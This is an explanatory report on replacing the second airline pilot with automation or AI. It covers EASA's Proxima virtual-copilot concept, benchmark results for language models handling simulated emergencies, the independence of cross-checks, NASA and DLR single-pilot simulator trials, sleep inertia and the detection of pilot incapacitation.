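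Proxima would configure the aircraft, including the landing gear, enter the route in the flight management system (the computer that stores and follows the flight plan), handle communication and manage failures. It would track what the pilot is doing and what the displays show, and respond if it had information the pilot could not see that was relevant to a decision. The pilot could talk to it, and it could answer questions, explain itself and argue. Cameras and sensors would monitor the pilot's gaze, blinking, grip on the controls, sweat, heartbeat and brain activity to estimate workload and detect incapacitation.

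The worked example is a flight from Paris to Frankfurt:

1. The aircraft is descending through about 10,000 feet with one pilot aboard, following an arrival route stored in the flight management system.
2. During the approach, the automatic flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot now has to fly by hand without a break, and decides to continue to the runway.
3. Proxima monitors the aircraft, the pilot's condition and any deviation from the intended path.
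4. Depending on what it detects, it interprets information for the pilot, starts a conversation, operates aircraft systems or speaks to air traffic control.
5. The pilot lands by hand.

Proxima takes the role of today's pilot monitoring, while the human remains the pilot flying. EASA chose the scenario to keep the pilot busy flying, which makes Proxima's help valuable but its decisions hard to supervise. Level 2B depends on a pilot who oversees those decisions and can override them. A pilot hand-flying an approach after a failure has little attention left to check whether Proxima has diagnosed the right fault or entered the right route.

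Air traffic controllers' role would officially stay the same, but they would have the small extra duty of telling the pilot if something made them doubt that Proxima was working properly. This is a useful outside check on what Proxima transmits, but controllers cannot see most of what it does in the cockpit.

The description is much less detailed than a design. EASA classifies Proxima as Level 2B but gives no safety assessment or failure rates, and doesn't say what happens if Proxima and the pilot disagree. The description also seems to have been written in haste. In the scenario, Proxima monitors "the still functioning" autopilot after the autopilot has failed, and the paragraph on expected benefits repeats the one about suggesting radio frequencies word for word. The description is useful for showing what a virtual copilot would do, but it isn't evidence that anyone can build one.

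In June 2026 EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 3 of the *Concept Paper* for comment. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (programs that reason from explicit rules and knowledge). Level 3 matters most for single-pilot flying, because Issue 2 had no guidance for a machine that must keep operating after its pilot has collapsed. EASA's announcement mentions no change to Proxima.

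### What prototypes have done so far

The real assistants are much narrower than Proxima. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested *AdaptiveCoPilot*, which only coaches pilots through preflight checks, on eight licensed pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit. A headset with near-infrared sensors measured blood flow at the front of the brain, and software classified the pilot's working memory, perception and attention each as underloaded, overloaded or in between. Microsoft's Phi-3 language model then chose what help to give, following 28 rules that the researchers had written after interviewing three experienced pilots.

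The system gave an overloaded pilot mainly visual cues, such as a ghostly hand pointing at the right switch, and gave an underloaded pilot more detail in several forms at once. If the pilot made a mistake or did nothing for 20 seconds, it offered help with the current step.

The researchers compared adaptive help with a baseline and with help chosen at random. Pilots using the adaptive version finished faster and were more often in the best range for working memory and perception. The random condition is a good control because it suggests that the timing and form of the help mattered, as well as getting help at all. But results from eight people doing preflight checks on the ground are weak evidence about how the system would perform during an engine fire at night, and it doesn't take over any of the pilot's work.

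The best numbers on emergencies come from *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 language models in the role of pilot monitoring in a simulated cockpit, with no human pilots involved. The 73 tasks covered engine failures, fires, electrical faults and other emergencies on two light aircraft, the single-engine Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44. A model could read instruments and set switches, and the simulation worked out the effects. To pass, a model had to reach every goal in the aircraft's handbook without breaking a safety rule. Breaking one meant failing the attempt, even if the model later corrected the mistake. Each model tried each task three times.

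The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, passed 72.6% of its 219 runs, and the worst passed 12.3%. Across all the models, two thirds of the failed runs achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but left another part of the procedure incomplete. GPT-5.6-sol missed a critical goal in at most six runs and broke a safety rule in six. Google's gemini-3.5-flash broke a safety rule once but completed just 59% of its runs.

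In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a general-purpose language model could work through most of these emergencies without a handbook or checklist. A real copilot, human or machine, would have the checklist, so the scores probably understate what these models could do in a well-designed cockpit. Newer models will probably score higher too. These results change the judgement Rutten and colleagues made a year earlier, in June 2025, that automation lacked the "nuance, critical thinking, and contextual understanding" of a trained pilot in an emergency.

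The bigger obstacle now is reliability. GPT-5.6-sol passed all three attempts on only 53% of the tasks. In many failed runs, a model skipped a step it had completed in another attempt at the same task. Models also sometimes disregarded evidence. One read an active electrical fire warning but treated it as probably left over from a fire that was already out.

Suppose that an emergency of this kind happens roughly once in 100,000 flight hours, and that mishandling it would be a hazardous failure condition, which should occur less than once in 10 million hours. If the pilot caught none of the machine's errors, the virtual copilot could mishandle at most one such emergency in 100. GPT-5.6-sol failed 27 runs in 100 by the strict standard, but fewer than three in 100 if only critical goals count. The second figure is fairly close to the requirement, though light-aircraft procedures are simpler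 than an airliner's, the model did not have to respond within seconds, and nobody tested human pilots on the same tasks.

Other projects have tested assistants with airline pilots or in flight, but have released fewer figures. Collins Aerospace and Boeing developed the Airborne Digital Assistant (AIR-DA) in an EU-funded project. The German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested it with 21 commercial pilots in a simulator in autumn 2025. AIR-DA followed the radio conversation and helped with clearances during taxi and take-off, supported decisions in the cruise, and helped prepare the arrival. Each pilot flew three scenarios with the assistant and three without, while the researchers tracked eye movements, decisions, workload and trust. DLR described the study before analysing the data.

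Another European project, DARWIN, has flown its Introductory Digital Co-Pilot. DLR's *DARWIN* page says flight trials confirmed that it reduced workload and could safely support both eMCO and SiPO. The page gives no figures for this strong claim, and DLR is a partner in the project. EvoFLIGHT aims to produce assistants that regulators could certify for cockpits with one or two pilots, but its description in CORDIS, the EU's research database, mainly covers aims.

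FOR-DEC AI, from the Spanish company Kairós Aeroespacial, is meant to support decisions that two pilots would make together. It organises information, compares options and points out uncertainties, loosely following the FORDEC method. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it was one of ten finalists, chosen from 50 entries, in EASA's first "AI Olympics" in September 2026. Conference attendees voted for the winners, so reaching the final does not amount to regulatory approval. The company says the pilot remains the decision-maker, which would put the system at about Level 1B. It also says in its brochure that it validated the system in an Airbus A350 simulator, but gives no results.

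Airbus signed an agreement with the French AI company Mistral in May 2026. The first intended uses are documentation and pilot assistance (Aviation Week, *Airbus' Link With Mistral AI Targets Documentation, Pilot Assistance*, 2026). Helping a pilot find a page in a manual is a much more limited task than noticing that the pilot has the wrong page, which a second pilot can do.

### When the checker makes the same mistake

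A cross-check is worth having only if the checker can be right when the pilot is wrong. SESAR JU, the EU partnership behind DARWIN, lists replacing the "second pair of eyes" among the project's challenges. Attentiveness is the easy part, since a computer never looks away. Independence is harder, and a little arithmetic explains why it matters more:

missed share = S + (1 − S) × M

S is the share of the pilot's errors whose cause also misleads the checker, and M is the chance that the checker misses an error when nothing has misled it. Suppose a human colleague has an S of 2% and an M of 3%. That colleague misses about 49 errors in every 1,000. A machine with an M of only 0.1% but an S of 5% misses about 51. These figures are invented, but whatever the figures, making the machine more attentive reduces only M, so the share of errors it misses can never fall below S.

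S is high when pilots check their own work, and it can also be high for a machine that uses the same data as the pilot. If a pilot enters a take-off weight of 260 tonnes for an aircraft that weighs 360, a program that calculates take-off speeds from that entry will produce the same dangerously low speeds as the pilot. To catch the mistake, the program needs another source for the weight, such as the airline's loading records or sensors in the landing gear. For every check, the designer has to ask where the machine gets its information and whether the pilot's mistake could have affected that source too.

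Separate data would not be enough if the machine made the same reasoning errors as other checkers. Yuan and colleagues studied the failures of four language models and found that in four types of emergency, at least three models gave the same kinds of wrong reason. The reasons sounded sensible as general aviation knowledge but conflicted with the aircraft's handbook. For example, after an electrical fire, one model left the standby battery off because switching it off had been part of the fire procedure, although the task was now to restore power.

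Better models were not much less prone to this. The researchers compared 20 tasks from those four types with 20 others that the weakest models had found equally hard. GPT-5.6-sol passed 80% of the other tasks but only 40% of the ones where models shared a misconception. An airline that used one company's model to check another's would therefore gain little on those tasks. Giving the models the handbook might fix the problem, but this experiment did not test that. Running the same model several times and taking a majority vote would help with random errors but not with a mistake that the model makes nearly every time.

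The order of events also affects independence. If a program displays a suggested frequency before the pilot has decided what the controller said, a pilot who half-heard the number may accept the suggestion. Their agreement is then not an independent check, because both answers depend on the program's result. In a better check, the pilot would set the frequency first, and the program would alert the pilot only if its own result differed. This would reduce the pilot's workload by less, so the same function cannot provide the full benefits of both an assistant and a check.

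Even an independent check fails if the pilot ignores it. A human first officer who sees the captain descending towards a hill can speak up and, as a last resort, take the controls. At Level 2B the pilot can override the machine, even when the pilot is wrong. Giving the machine final authority would prevent this, but the machine could then overrule a pilot who was right. Some airliners already limit what a pilot can command, for example by preventing a pull on the controls from stalling the aircraft. That works because the limit is simple to define and rarely wrong, but there is no comparable rule for when a machine should overrule a pilot's choice of airport.

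Two human pilots are not fully independent either, because they look at many of the same instruments and learn the same procedures. A junior first officer may also be slow to contradict a captain for fear of harming their career, which would not affect a machine. A virtual copilot could be better than a human at catching wrong altitudes and skipped checklist items but much worse at questioning a bad plan. A safety case would have to measure these abilities separately, because an average could hide the weakness in questioning plans.

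### Boredom, over-reliance and loss of skill

Giving the second pilot's tasks to a machine changes the remaining pilot's job. Pilots surveyed for EASA's research project feared that flying alone would increase loneliness, boredom and fatigue. Rutten and colleagues found little research on boredom, and what they found relied on pilots' own ratings. One study of airline pilots linked boredom with more frequent lapses of attention, and a 2004 Airbus guide reported that alertness falls most during the monotonous part of the cruise. Those pilots had a colleague to talk to, so a pilot alone for hours would presumably find it harder to stay alert, but nobody has good data on how much harder.

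One remedy is to give an underloaded pilot more to do or read, as AdaptiveCoPilot does. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a system which keeps changing its behaviour can confuse or distract its user. The pilot may also learn that a machine's messages are not worth reading if it sends them mainly to keep the pilot awake.

Over-reliance tends to grow as a machine improves. If a virtual copilot suggests the wrong radio frequency once in 10,000 times, a pilot who receives 20 suggestions a flight on 400 flights a year would see a wrong one about every 15 months. After thousands of correct suggestions, few people would check the next one carefully. EASA names complacency and over-reliance as risks even for this simple function. People can also trust a system too little, for example after a run of false alarms, and then ignore the warnings that matter. In its 2026 paper, EASA warns that putting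 a human "in the loop" is not enough, and that authorities should ask whether the human's expected role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations.

Manual flying skill fades for a similar reason. The more the automation flies, the less practice the pilot gets, and a failure that forces the pilot to take over is likely to come at a bad moment. In Proxima's Frankfurt approach, the pilot has to fly by hand from the descent to the runway, after perhaps months of watching the autopilot, with no other pilot to take over. Pilots could practise in simulators or by hand-flying on quiet days. In a two-pilot crew, one can practise while the other watches, but a single pilot who is practising has less attention left for monitoring, so the virtual copilot would have to be good enough to supervise.

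All of these problems exist in today's cockpits, so a fair comparison would measure how much worse they become with only one pilot. Workload alone is a poor measure of this, because an assistant that makes every normal flight easier could still leave the pilot less able to cope when it stops working. A one-afternoon trial would also not detect skills that fade over years.

### Airbus's seven design aims

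Airbus presented its design aims for eMCO in December 2022. Rutten and colleagues, who think they may apply to SiPO as well, list seven:

1. Manage incapacitation and drowsiness.
2. Simplify the pilot's interaction with the cockpit and reduce workload.
3. Give the pilot better support in managing system failures.
4. Make the aircraft more resilient in abnormal events.
5. Reduce the risk of error.
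6. Preserve the pilot's role and responsibilities.
7. Allow a safe lavatory break on long flights.

The list covers most of the second pilot's work, though as of 2025 manufacturers had not explained how they would achieve these aims. The fifth aim is the closest to cross-checking and also the vaguest. A simpler cockpit would prevent some errors, but something independent would still have to catch others. The sixth aim conflicts with the first, because a pilot who keeps today's responsibilities must be able to overrule the automation, while an aircraft that can handle the pilot's incapacitation must at some point stop accepting the pilot's commands.

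Covering a lavatory break is one of the more demanding aims. During eMCO, one pilot may be asleep when the other leaves the seat, and on a SiPO flight there is no other pilot. Nobody is then at the controls for several minutes. If the cabin loses pressure or another aircraft comes too close, the automation has to keep the flight safe until a pilot gets back. It would need Level 3 authority for those minutes, even on an ordinary flight with a healthy crew.

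## What have simulator trials with one pilot found?

Airline pilots who flew alone in the three main simulator trials kept control of the aircraft, but they worked harder when systems failed and had nobody beside them to catch their mistakes. NASA ran one trial with the FAA, and Germany's DLR ran the other two for EASA's 2022–2025 research project on eMCO and SiPO. All three trials used today's cockpits, so they give some idea of what is lost without a second pilot, but not of how much of that a virtual copilot could replace.

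### NASA's Boeing 737 trial

NASA began exploring single-pilot airliners in 2012, according to Johnson's *Reduced Crew / Single Pilot Operations for Commercial Aircraft*. Five years later, Randall Bailey and colleagues published *An Assessment of Reduced Crew and Single Pilot Operations in Commercial Transport Aircraft Operations*, which compared three crew arrangements in the same simulator. Werfelman's *Cutting Back?* (2018) describes the trial in detail.

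Thirty-six Boeing 737-800 pilots, in 18 crews of two from the same airline, flew from Denver to Albuquerque, which takes about 85 minutes. Some flights had a normal crew of two. On others, one of the two pilots "rested" behind a device that blocked sight and sound until the other asked for help, much as in eMCO. On the rest, a captain or first officer sat alone in the left seat, as in SiPO. The researchers also set up six failures, including unreliable airspeed readings, a fuel leak, the loss of both electrical generators, and a runaway rudder trim, which pushes the aircraft's nose to one side and makes the pilot push against the controls to correct it.

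Every flight ended in a safe landing, including those with one pilot. But when something failed, lone pilots had a significantly higher workload than either kind of two-person crew. Once workload passed a certain level, pilots began to drop tasks, and then left steps out or did them wrongly. Crews of two followed checklists more consistently and accurately, and held the flight path better. Pilots made errors in all three arrangements, and made more alone than with a resting colleague, though the error analysis was unfinished at publication.

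The perfect landing record is only limited evidence of safety. Even if lone pilots crashed after 3% of such failures, which would be a terrible rate, there would be about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing 100 safe landings in a row. The dropped tasks and skipped steps are more informative because they happen often enough to show up in a small trial.

The second pilot helped partly by adding knowledge. Either pilot might remember that Grand Junction, a little-used airport in Colorado, was close enough to land at, or that losing the generators would affect cabin pressure, an effect the checklist did not mention. A virtual copilot could plausibly supply both facts. With the runaway rudder trim, the second pilot also added physical strength, and a virtual copilot could provide that help only if it had control of the rudder.

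After each flight, the pilots rated how safe it had been. They rated normal flights with two pilots, or with one of the two resting, as completely acceptable or close to it. They rated normal flights alone as unacceptable, although nothing had gone wrong, so they were presumably judging what could have happened. Pilots have jobs to protect, but these pilots accepted a resting colleague on a normal flight, so they weren't rejecting every change. When systems failed, they generally rated flying alone or with a resting colleague as unacceptable. Even with a full crew, they rated the loss of both generators and the runaway trim as close to unacceptable. Without its generators, the aircraft has no autopilot or automatic throttle, so the crew must fly by hand to the runway.

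Some pilots thought SiPO would be more acceptable with a "virtual co-pilot", which in this trial meant a trained person on the ground. Bailey and colleagues wanted systems that could accept delegated tasks and communicate in ordinary language. They did not think more of the existing automation, which they called "strong, silent and yet brittle", would be enough.

### A sick passenger and a double hydraulic failure

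DLR's larger trial took place in Munich in September 2024, in a certified simulator of the Airbus A350, a long-haul airliner. Nine crews each flew two scenarios in which the captain left the cockpit during the cruise and the other pilot, usually a senior first officer, flew alone (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). The captains waited awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar and came back within about four minutes of a call. To imitate the grogginess of waking up, the procedure barred them from touching anything or joining in decisions until 15 minutes after the call.

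One scenario was a medical emergency on the way from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires:

1. Ten minutes after the captain leaves, the cabin crew report a dizzy passenger. The wind at Lisbon, the obvious place to divert to, is getting worse.
2. Ten minutes later, the passenger is unconscious.
3. After another ten minutes, the passenger is awake and stable, and a doctor is helping.
4. Five minutes after that, the passenger has a heart attack, and the doctor wants to land as soon as possible. Lisbon has closed because of the crosswind.

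The procedure didn't specify when to call the captain in such a case. Four of the lone pilots called after the first or second report, expecting the workload to rise, and the other five waited for the last report.

The other scenario began near the start of the Atlantic crossing on a flight from Munich to San Francisco. One of the aircraft's two hydraulic systems overheated, and the lone pilot had to shut off its pumps and call the captain. As the captain sat down, the other hydraulic system began to leak. The aircraft then depended on its electrical backup, and the pilot flying was supposed to work through the checklists for both failures without help.

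The pilots rated their mental workload from 0 to 10. While they were alone or waiting out the 15 minutes, the median was 3 for the medical emergency and 7.9 for the hydraulic failure. Individual ratings varied widely. In the hydraulic failure, two pilots gave 10 and two gave 0. A low self-rating could come from a pilot who found the job easy or from one who was reluctant to admit that it was hard.

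The true workload of a pilot alone could be higher, because many captains started helping before the required 15 minutes were up. Five of the nine did so in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one, often by calculating the landing distance. The autopilot also kept working throughout. Several pilots said the same failure would have been much harder in an older or less automated Airbus, and one said it would be "really hard" when flying by hand.

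Two of the errors in the trial help show how useful a cross-check is. In one, a lone pilot accidentally switched off the autopilot seconds after the first hydraulic failure. This set off another warning, and the pilot quickly switched the autopilot back on. Without that simple alarm, the pilot would have needed a colleague to notice the mistake.

The other error was choosing a closed airport. One lone pilot had information about the closure but overlooked it and decided to divert to Lisbon, noticing the mistake only while reviewing the events and the decision with the captain. They changed course for Faro, which added a few minutes to the flight. Rutten and colleagues cite this in the project's final report as an example of "the vulnerability of single pilot decision making". But in another crew, a captain who had just come back and had not yet seen the official notice about the airport also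 chose Lisbon at first. A program that compared the chosen airport with current notices would probably have caught both mistakes.

In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose an airport before the captain had returned and finished the 15 minutes. Crews later changed four of those choices. One change was the switch from Lisbon to Faro. Another crew switched from Prestwick to Shannon, which had a longer runway and better weather.

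The remaining two crews switched from nearer airports to London, and it is doubtful that this made them safer. Three crews had calculated their landing distance without the thrust reversers, which help an aircraft slow down after touchdown and were still working, so every runway except London's looked too short. Flying there meant about another hour in the air with a double hydraulic failure, while the aircraft displayed a red message to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch could not establish whether the crews had left out the reversers on purpose, but having two pilots did not prevent it. How often crews revise a decision is therefore a poor measure of what the second pilot contributes, unless someone also judges whether each revision was an improvement.

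Two pilots can also create their own workload. After the captain returned, one crew chose a very close airport for the sick passenger and had to descend steeply with the speed brakes out. They sent a message asking about medical care there but never checked for a reply. The pilot flying gave the highest workload ratings of the scenario.

The trial also tried to measure how well the pilots understood the situation, again by self-rating. In the hydraulic failure, the returning captains had a median score of 46.9, against 32.8 for the pilots who had been there all along. That is odd until one looks at the formula:

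awareness = understanding − (demand − supply)

"Demand" is how complex and changeable the situation seems, and "supply" is the attention a pilot has for it, including spare mental capacity. A captain who is only watching has more spare capacity, so they can score higher without knowing more about the situation. These scores are therefore weak evidence that a pilot can quickly catch up after a rest.

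Most importantly, no crews flew the same scenarios with both pilots at the controls from the start, so the trial can't show how much of what went wrong with one pilot would also have gone wrong with two.

### Fatigue, boredom and an engine fire

In DLR's smaller trial, the resting pilot could actually sleep. Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier (2025) report in *Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* that they wanted ten crews to fly twice each in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, but after ten months of recruiting they had five crews, who flew once each. The volunteers received only expenses, had to arrive at 3 a.m., and were taking part in research on a subject that is politically sensitive among pilots.

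They had slept for an average of 3.6 hours. The simulated flight began at six, and half an hour later the first officer went to sleep in the reclined cockpit seat, wearing electrodes that recorded brain activity, while the captain flew alone. Two crews completed the planned two and a half hours this way. For the other three, a controller announced after 67 minutes that the destination had closed, so the captain had to wake the first officer. An engine caught fire three minutes after the announcement. The first two crews had the same closure and fire about 40 minutes after their rest period ended.

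Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while flying alone, which the project's final report gives as "80%" of crews. The two who flew alone for the full period averaged 8 or more on a nine-point sleepiness scale for much of it, and both said they were bored. Several captains believed they had experienced micro-sleeps, brief lapses into sleep that a person may barely notice. Nobody can check this, because only the first officers wore electrodes.

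It is unclear how much of the fatigue came from being alone. These captains had been up since the middle of the night and were not allowed coffee, food or sugary drinks in the simulator, which they said would normally have helped. Again, there was no comparison with two pilots who both stayed awake. Some captains also said that they moved less and called the cabin or air traffic control less often for fear of waking their colleague. That problem would not arise in SiPO, because there would be no colleague to wake.

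The crews handled the engine fire about equally fast, whether the first officer had just woken up or had been awake for an hour:

| Average time after the fire started | First officer awake for about an hour (2 crews) | First officer just woken (3 crews) |
|---|---|---|
| Fire button pushed | 0.9 minutes | 1.0 minutes |
| First extinguisher released | 1.0 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Second extinguisher released | 1.8 minutes | 2.0 minutes |
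| Fire warning cleared | 2.3 minutes | 6.1 minutes |

The difference in the last row comes largely from one crew that took 11 minutes, and clearing the warning is not urgent. Both pilots were awake and in the cockpit during every fire, so the trial didn't compare one pilot with two. The closest result to single-pilot operation came from one interrupted crew whose first officer felt unfit to act. The captain did both jobs, checked the actions alone, and succeeded, but reported that it took extra effort.

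After hearing that the airport had closed, another captain worked more slowly to give the first officer more time to wake up. The captain later wondered whether eMCO might lead pilots to make unsafe decisions like this, a problem that measuring reaction times would not reveal.

### How long does it take to wake up?

Sleep inertia is the grogginess and slower, less accurate thinking that follow waking. Rutten and colleagues concluded from earlier research that it can last up to 35 minutes. It is worst right after waking, then fades quickly at first and more slowly later. Waking from deep sleep or in the middle of the night generally makes it worse.

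Evidence from pilots is scarce. None of the studies that the project reviewed had tested them, as Dorothee Fischer, who led the review, acknowledged at a workshop in February 2024 (Ferraiuolo, 2024, *Second Stakeholder Engagement Workshop Minutes of the Meeting*). The A320 trial did test pilots, but under fairly mild conditions. The four first officers with usable sleep recordings all woke from light sleep, in the morning, and the two whose rest was interrupted had been awake for about four minutes when the engine fire started. The researchers also measured mainly speed, which sleep inertia affects less than accuracy. The fire had a clear checklist to follow. Choosing an airport in bad weather has none, but the trial was too small for an analysis of the crews' diversion decisions.

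Pilots already take short naps in their seats on some two-pilot flights, a practice called controlled rest. EASA's guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes and adds 20 minutes of recovery before the pilot may take control. An eMCO rest would last two hours or more. The longer sleep should reduce fatigue more, but it also gives the pilot more time to fall into deep sleep, the worst state to be woken from.

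In the NASA trial, the resting pilot was awake behind a blindfold. One pilot who took part thought a resting colleague would be no problem if a reliable system could bring them back within 90 seconds. But a pilot who had been asleep might return to the seat in that time and still think poorly for another half an hour.

A fixed waiting period after waking is unlikely to solve this. Most of the A350 captains could not sit and watch for 15 minutes while a first officer dealt with an emergency, and several pilots called the rule artificial. Letting pilots decide when they are ready isn't safe either, because people who have just woken up tend to overestimate how well they can perform. Rutten and colleagues want guidelines that specify which information and decisions a waking pilot can safely handle, but nobody yet has the data to write them.

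After a rapid loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a person can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds. Rutten and colleagues were not sure that a sleeping pilot could wake up, realise what was happening and put on an oxygen mask in that time.

### The toilet problem

Healthy pilots go to the toilet about once every two hours on average, and the eMCO rest period in the trials lasted two and a half hours, so a typical pilot might well need a break before the resting colleague is due back. Some medical conditions, as well as menstruation, make the need more frequent or harder to predict. Rutten and colleagues also expect the lone pilot to keep a lap belt fastened throughout the rest period, in case of turbulence.

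The lone pilot could wake the colleague but should then wait for the sleep inertia to pass. A pilot who cannot wait has to leave the controls to someone who is still half asleep. Rutten and colleagues say the absent pilot must count as incapacitated during that time. Pilots in the A320 trial thought going without a toilet for more than two hours was nearly impossible, and possibly a bigger problem than fatigue.

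Shorter rest periods would help, but they leave less time for sleep. First officers in the A320 trial took an average of 14 minutes to fall asleep, and the procedure reserved the last 20 minutes for waking up. In a 90-minute rest period, that leaves 56 minutes of sleep at best. The two first officers who had the full rest period slept for an average of 99 minutes.

### What the verdict of June 2025 means

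The project's final report, dated June 2025, concludes that an equivalent level of safety between eMCO and normal two-pilot flying "can currently not be demonstrated". It doesn't conclude that eMCO is more dangerous, but whoever wants to change the crew must show that the change is as safe, so missing evidence is enough to prevent approval.

The verdict rests mainly on a review of the tasks and emergencies of a cruise flight by Rutten and colleagues, with the simulator trials supplying examples. They found no adequate replacement for the second pilot in detecting incapacitation and cross-checking. Sleep inertia was the other main gap. Fourteen crews were too few to settle the question, and Niedermeier and Buch say they could not estimate how likely each hazard was. Suppose that two-pilot crews make a serious mistake on one difficult flight in ten, and lone pilots on one in five. Researchers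 would need around 200 flights with each crew size to have an 80% chance of detecting that doubling.

The verdict applies to the cockpits of the time, because manufacturers had not given the researchers details of their new systems. EASA used the current cockpit design as its reference and said the result matched its expectations. A manufacturer with a much better cockpit could accept the verdict and still argue that it does not apply to its aircraft. EASA has since shifted its focus to testing new cockpit technology on flights with two pilots.

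Neither DLR trial included a machine-learned copilot, but the A350 pilots suggested some of what one might do. They wanted a system that recommends diversion airports based on the weather and landing performance, automatic cross-checks of a lone pilot's actions, and a landing calculator that receives the aircraft's failures automatically. The calculator would need only conventional software. It would save work, but it would not necessarily have corrected the calculations in which three crews ruled out every airport but London. Those three had entered the hydraulic failure correctly, as had the other six crews, but had left out the reversers.

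### Which results apply to a flight with only one pilot?

Most of the DLR findings concern eMCO, and only some of them carry over to SiPO.

| Finding | Does it apply to SiPO? |
|---|---|
| High workload in a complex failure | Yes, and it could last until landing because no colleague comes back |
| Mistakes that a colleague later corrects | Yes, but something else would have to correct them |
| Fatigue and boredom | Partly; the flights would probably be shorter, but the pilot would be alone for all of them |
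| Toilet breaks | Yes, on all but short flights, and automation would have to cover them |
| Sleep inertia | No, unless airlines let the only pilot nap |
| Reluctance to wake the captain | No, because the only pilot would be the captain |
| Equally fast response to an engine fire | Hardly, because two pilots were present each time |

The reluctance to wake a captain may have made the lone pilots in the A350 perform worse than SiPO pilots would. One senior first officer said diverting was not a first officer's decision, and another pilot kept flying towards Iceland with a double hydraulic failure while waiting for the captain to be ready. A captain flying alone would have less reason to delay. But the A350 pilots also knew help was a few minutes away, which probably improved their performance.

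DLR ended the A350 runs once the crew had chosen an airport, and the A320 runs once the fire was out, so only NASA's trial required lone pilots to fly the approach and land, often the busiest part of a flight. None of the three trials tested what happens when the pilot collapses. DLR considered including incapacitation, but it would have needed an actor to play the pilot, and the researchers chose other events.

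Trials with an AI assistant have begun. DLR's AIR-DA trial has the same pilots fly with and without one, which is a good way to test whether it helps. Proving that a lone pilot with the assistant is equivalent to an ordinary two-pilot crew would require comparing the two when they face the same failures. The flights would have to continue to the runway, and some should include bad advice from the assistant to measure how often a lone pilot notices it.

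## What happens if the only pilot is incapacitated?

If the only pilot collapses, the aircraft has to detect the collapse, decide to act, take control, choose an airport and land. In a two-pilot crew, the other pilot does all of this. Under the calculation from the 1% rule, the five automated steps together may fail in no more than about one in 1,000 incapacitations. If that allowance is split equally, each step may fail in no more than about one in 5,000.

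An ordinary autopilot covers little of this chain, because it only follows the route and altitude that a pilot has set. In 2005, lack of oxygen incapacitated both pilots of a Helios Airways Boeing 737 bound for Athens. The autopilot flew the aircraft to the Athens area and circled there until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people aboard died.

### Ten minutes with nobody flying

A more recent case ended well. On 17 February 2024, a Lufthansa Airbus A321 with 205 people aboard was flying over Spain at 35,000 feet, on its way from Frankfurt to Seville. The Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission's *Technical report IN-001/2024* (2024), by Spain's accident investigators, gives the sequence:

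1. The captain left for the lavatory. Thirty-six seconds later, the co-pilot, now alone, had a seizure.
2. Over the next 46 seconds, the co-pilot unknowingly switched off a flight-control computer, changed the weather radar's mode and pushed hard on the right rudder pedal. The aircraft rolled by five degrees, and the autopilot corrected it.
3. Almost three minutes into the seizure, an air traffic controller began calling the aircraft and got no answer to three calls. Another Lufthansa flight then contacted the next controller, and the first controller mistook it for the silent one.
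4. After seven minutes, the captain returned and tried five times to get in with the normal door code. A flight attendant called the cockpit, also without success.
5. The captain entered the emergency code. Before the door unlocked automatically, the co-pilot, pale and sweating, opened it from inside. Ten minutes had passed since the seizure began.

The captain landed in Madrid about 20 minutes later. An undiagnosed neurological condition had caused the incapacitation, and a medical examination could not have found it before the first symptoms.

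The autopilot stayed on partly by luck. It disconnects if someone pushes a rudder pedal far enough, which takes roughly 450 to 500 newtons, and the co-pilot pushed with 488. The Civil Aviation Accident and Incident Investigation Commission also searched a European database covering 2019 to October 2024 and found three other flights on which a pilot suddenly collapsed and moved the controls. The autopilot disconnected on two of them, but both pilots were in the cockpit each time and the healthy one took over at once.

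On a single-pilot flight, there would have been no captain to return to the cockpit. The aircraft would have needed a way to prevent the incapacitated pilot's foot from interfering with the autopilot, and a system to detect that the pilot was ill.

### How fast detection has to be

In the study by Harper and colleagues, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice a colleague's subtle incapacitation, with times ranging from 30 seconds to four minutes. That average is the usual benchmark, and Rutten, Zon and Roelen want a monitor for eMCO to perform about as well. In the cruise, with the autopilot on, 90 seconds is usually quick enough.

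Near the ground, incapacitation must be detected very quickly. An airliner on a normal approach descends at roughly 700 feet a minute, so it covers the last 1,000 feet in less than 90 seconds. If the pilot is flying by hand and slumps onto the controls, there may be only a few seconds to react. Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck therefore call for almost instant detection during take-off and landing, protection that keeps the aircraft within safe limits, or both. Protection looks more achievable, because a computer can measure a dangerous descent rate in a fraction of a second, while no sensor can establish that quickly whether a person is able to fly.

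How often detection may acceptably fail depends on who else is aboard. In their 2024 report for EASA, Rutten, Roelen and colleagues grade a failure to detect incapacitation during eMCO as major, which sets a target of at most one per 100,000 flight hours. This makes more sense as a limit on how often the monitor may break down than on how often a collapse may go undetected, because pilots collapse less than once in a million hours and an aircraft with no monitor would meet the second limit. Simons, Maher and colleagues (2025), in *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations*, think a sudden collapse might be catastrophic even in eMCO, because the pilot may be unable to wake the resting pilot. On a single-pilot flight there is nobody to wake, so an undetected collapse has to count as catastrophic.

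### Ways to detect an incapacitated pilot

Pilots use many signs to recognise that a colleague is incapacitated. In the survey for EASA's project, 3,369 pilots had seen a colleague with closed eyes, 2,060 had found one unresponsive, 1,943 had noticed inappropriate actions or reactions, and 1,042 had noticed irrational behaviour. A camera could detect closed eyes, but to recognise an irrational decision, a machine would have to compare it with what a sensible pilot would do in the same situation.

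Each method has different weaknesses:

| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss | What can cause false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera on the eyes and face | Sleep and drowsiness | Confusion in a pilot whose eyes are open | Sunglasses, changing light, drooping eyelids |
| Heart sensor on the chest or wrist | A stopped heart, some abnormal rhythms | Illness that leaves the pulse normal | Movement, talking, a badly fitted strap |
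| Brain sensor on the head | Sleep, very high or low mental activity | Rapid changes, if it measures blood oxygen | Electrical interference, poor contact |
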